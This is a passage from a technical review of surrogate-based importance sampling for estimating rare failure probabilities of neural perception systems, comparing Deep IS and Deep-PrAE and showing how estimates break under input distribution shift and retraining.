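*Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, by Arief, Cen and colleagues, describes Deep IS, a method that uses the surrogate's predicted failure region without enlarging it. Deep IS finds the region's dominating points, draws inputs around them and runs the true system on each input, so it estimates P itself rather than a bound on it.

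One experiment tested MicronNet, a traffic-sign classifier with 98.7% accuracy, by adding Gaussian noise to 32 × 32 pixel images. The surrogate was a small network trained on 40,000 images without added noise to predict which ones MicronNet would misclassify. It was right 96.5% of the time. If the training images had MicronNet's usual error rate, a surrogate that always predicted a correct classification would be right 98.7% of the time. The search for dominating points ran for 72 hours and stopped at the first 100, although many more remained.

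*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) extends the comparison to a simulated car in a cut-in manoeuvre and adds a version of Deep-PrAE that improves its surrogate over several batches. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the plain-sampling value, and the reduction in samples needed to reach a relative error of 20% (driving) or 10% (traffic signs).

| Method | Driving: estimate | Driving: saving | Traffic signs: estimate | Traffic signs: saving |
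|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep IS | 1.01 | 2.4-fold | 1.02 | 43-fold |
| Deep-PrAE | 5.33 | 13-fold | 14.26 | 154-fold |
| Deep-PrAE in batches | 2.49 | 11-fold | 9.54 | 91-fold |

Deep-PrAE's larger savings come partly from its looser target. It estimates the probability of a region 14 times as likely as the true traffic-sign failures, and plain sampling would need only about one-fourteenth as many samples to estimate that probability. When both methods target this same region, Deep-PrAE needs about one-eleventh as many samples as plain sampling.

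The close agreement for Deep IS on traffic signs is partly luck. At a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, the 18 million plain samples would contain about 36 failures, so the reference estimate from them has a typical error of 17%. With more noise and a failure probability of about 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, the saving was only two-fold and the estimate was 9% too low.

The largest reported saving is 659-fold, at the rarest noise setting. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* used a formula to calculate how much computation plain sampling would need, because running it would have taken too long, so this estimate has no independent check. The reported savings also don't count the 72-hour search. Arief, Cen and colleagues acknowledge that Deep IS has a much weaker guarantee than Deep-PrAE. If the surrogate misses a failure region, the dominating points will leave it out too, and the estimate will probably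 be too low.

### When the inputs change

Surrogate methods are designed to focus on inputs where p is high. AK-MCS chooses from a pool drawn from p, and Dubourg and colleagues' proposal is proportional to p. One design rule in *Adaptive design of experiments via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explicitly allows larger errors on improbable inputs. This makes sense for estimating P, but it leaves the surrogate least accurate on improbable inputs, which may become common after release.

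A shift in the input distribution multiplies the probability that the surrogate and the network disagree by the mean density ratio over the inputs on which they disagree. The failure probability changes in the same way, except that the mean is taken over the failures. For example, if a shift makes missed failures 1,000 times as likely, their probability rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴.

A fairly small shift in the input distribution can make an accurate estimate badly wrong. Suppose the system fails when x is above 4 or below −5.2, and the surrogate has missed the lower region. That region has a probability of 10⁻⁷, only 0.3% of the total failure probability, so the original estimate is very accurate. If the mean of x then moves from 0 to −1.5, the lower region's probability rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The surrogate still counts only failures above 4, so its estimate falls to 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. The true failure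 probability has more than tripled, and the estimate is now about 5,700 times too low.

### Why the stated uncertainty may give no warning

A Gaussian process's uncertainty is higher far from its tests, which should help reveal a shift. But how quickly the uncertainty grows depends on the length scale ℓ, which the software fits to the existing tests. If g varies slowly where p is high and quickly elsewhere, the fitted ℓ will be too long for the new inputs.

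With the squared-exponential kernel and a single test at distance d, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = s\,\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}$$

where s is the typical size of the variation in g. Take an input 2 units from the test, with a predicted value equal to s. If ℓ is 5, σ is 0.38s and the prediction is 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so AK-MCS would accept it as safe. If the right value of ℓ there is 1, σ is 0.99s, the prediction is only one standard deviation above zero, and the input needs a test.

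Neural-network surrogates have a similar problem. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of estimating classifiers' uncertainty as the inputs shifted further from the training data. All the methods gave less reliable probabilities as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not ensure good calibration after a shift. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, generally performed best. The classifiers handled images, text and advertising clicks, so the evidence for failure surrogates is indirect. But a failure surrogate has a harder task, because failures are so rare that confident errors on even a tiny share of inputs can outnumber them.

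### Widening the range and testing again

A tester who expects the input distribution to change can fit the surrogate over a wider range from the start. The performance function of an unchanged network doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so the tester can use one surrogate for many input distributions. In the example above, if the tester draws 10,000 candidates from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, about 47 of them will be below −5.2, compared with 0.001 on average under p. The tester still has to run the network on some of these inputs, but can then weight the surrogate's predictions for whichever mean turns out to be right.

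If a change also affects how the network responds to the same scene, as fog does for a runway detector, the surrogate must take the parameter describing that change as an input.

Fresh tests from the deployment distribution are a more direct check. The tester runs the network on n new inputs and counts the missed failures m and the false alarms a. If P̂′ is the surrogate's estimate for the new distribution, a corrected estimate is

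$$\hat P'_{\text{corrected}} = \hat P' + \frac{m-a}{n}$$

This is unbiased if the tester hasn't used the new inputs to fit the surrogate. In the example, 30,000 fresh tests have a 96% chance of including at least one missed failure. Before the shift, the tester would have needed about 32 million tests for the same chance. The shift makes the missed region both dangerous and easier to find, but 30,000 tests still take 500 hours if a person spends one minute judging each.

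Metamodel-based importance sampling also needs new tests after a shift, because its correction factor applies only to the distribution the tester measured it on. In the example, the true factor was 1.003 before the shift and about 5,700 after it.

Retraining the network changes g. If retraining alters the pass-or-fail result on one input in 10,000, even a surrogate that matched the old network perfectly will disagree with the new one with probability 10⁻⁴, while a benchmark of 10,000 inputs will show about one changed result. The tester therefore has to run the new network before relying on the surrogate again. Stored inputs near the old boundary are a good place to start, and the old surrogate can supply the prior mean, so the new Gaussian process only has to learn what changed. But far from the new tests, its predictions return to those of the old surrogate. To have any chance of finding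 new kinds of failure, the tester also needs to run the retrained network on inputs that the old surrogate predicted to be safe.
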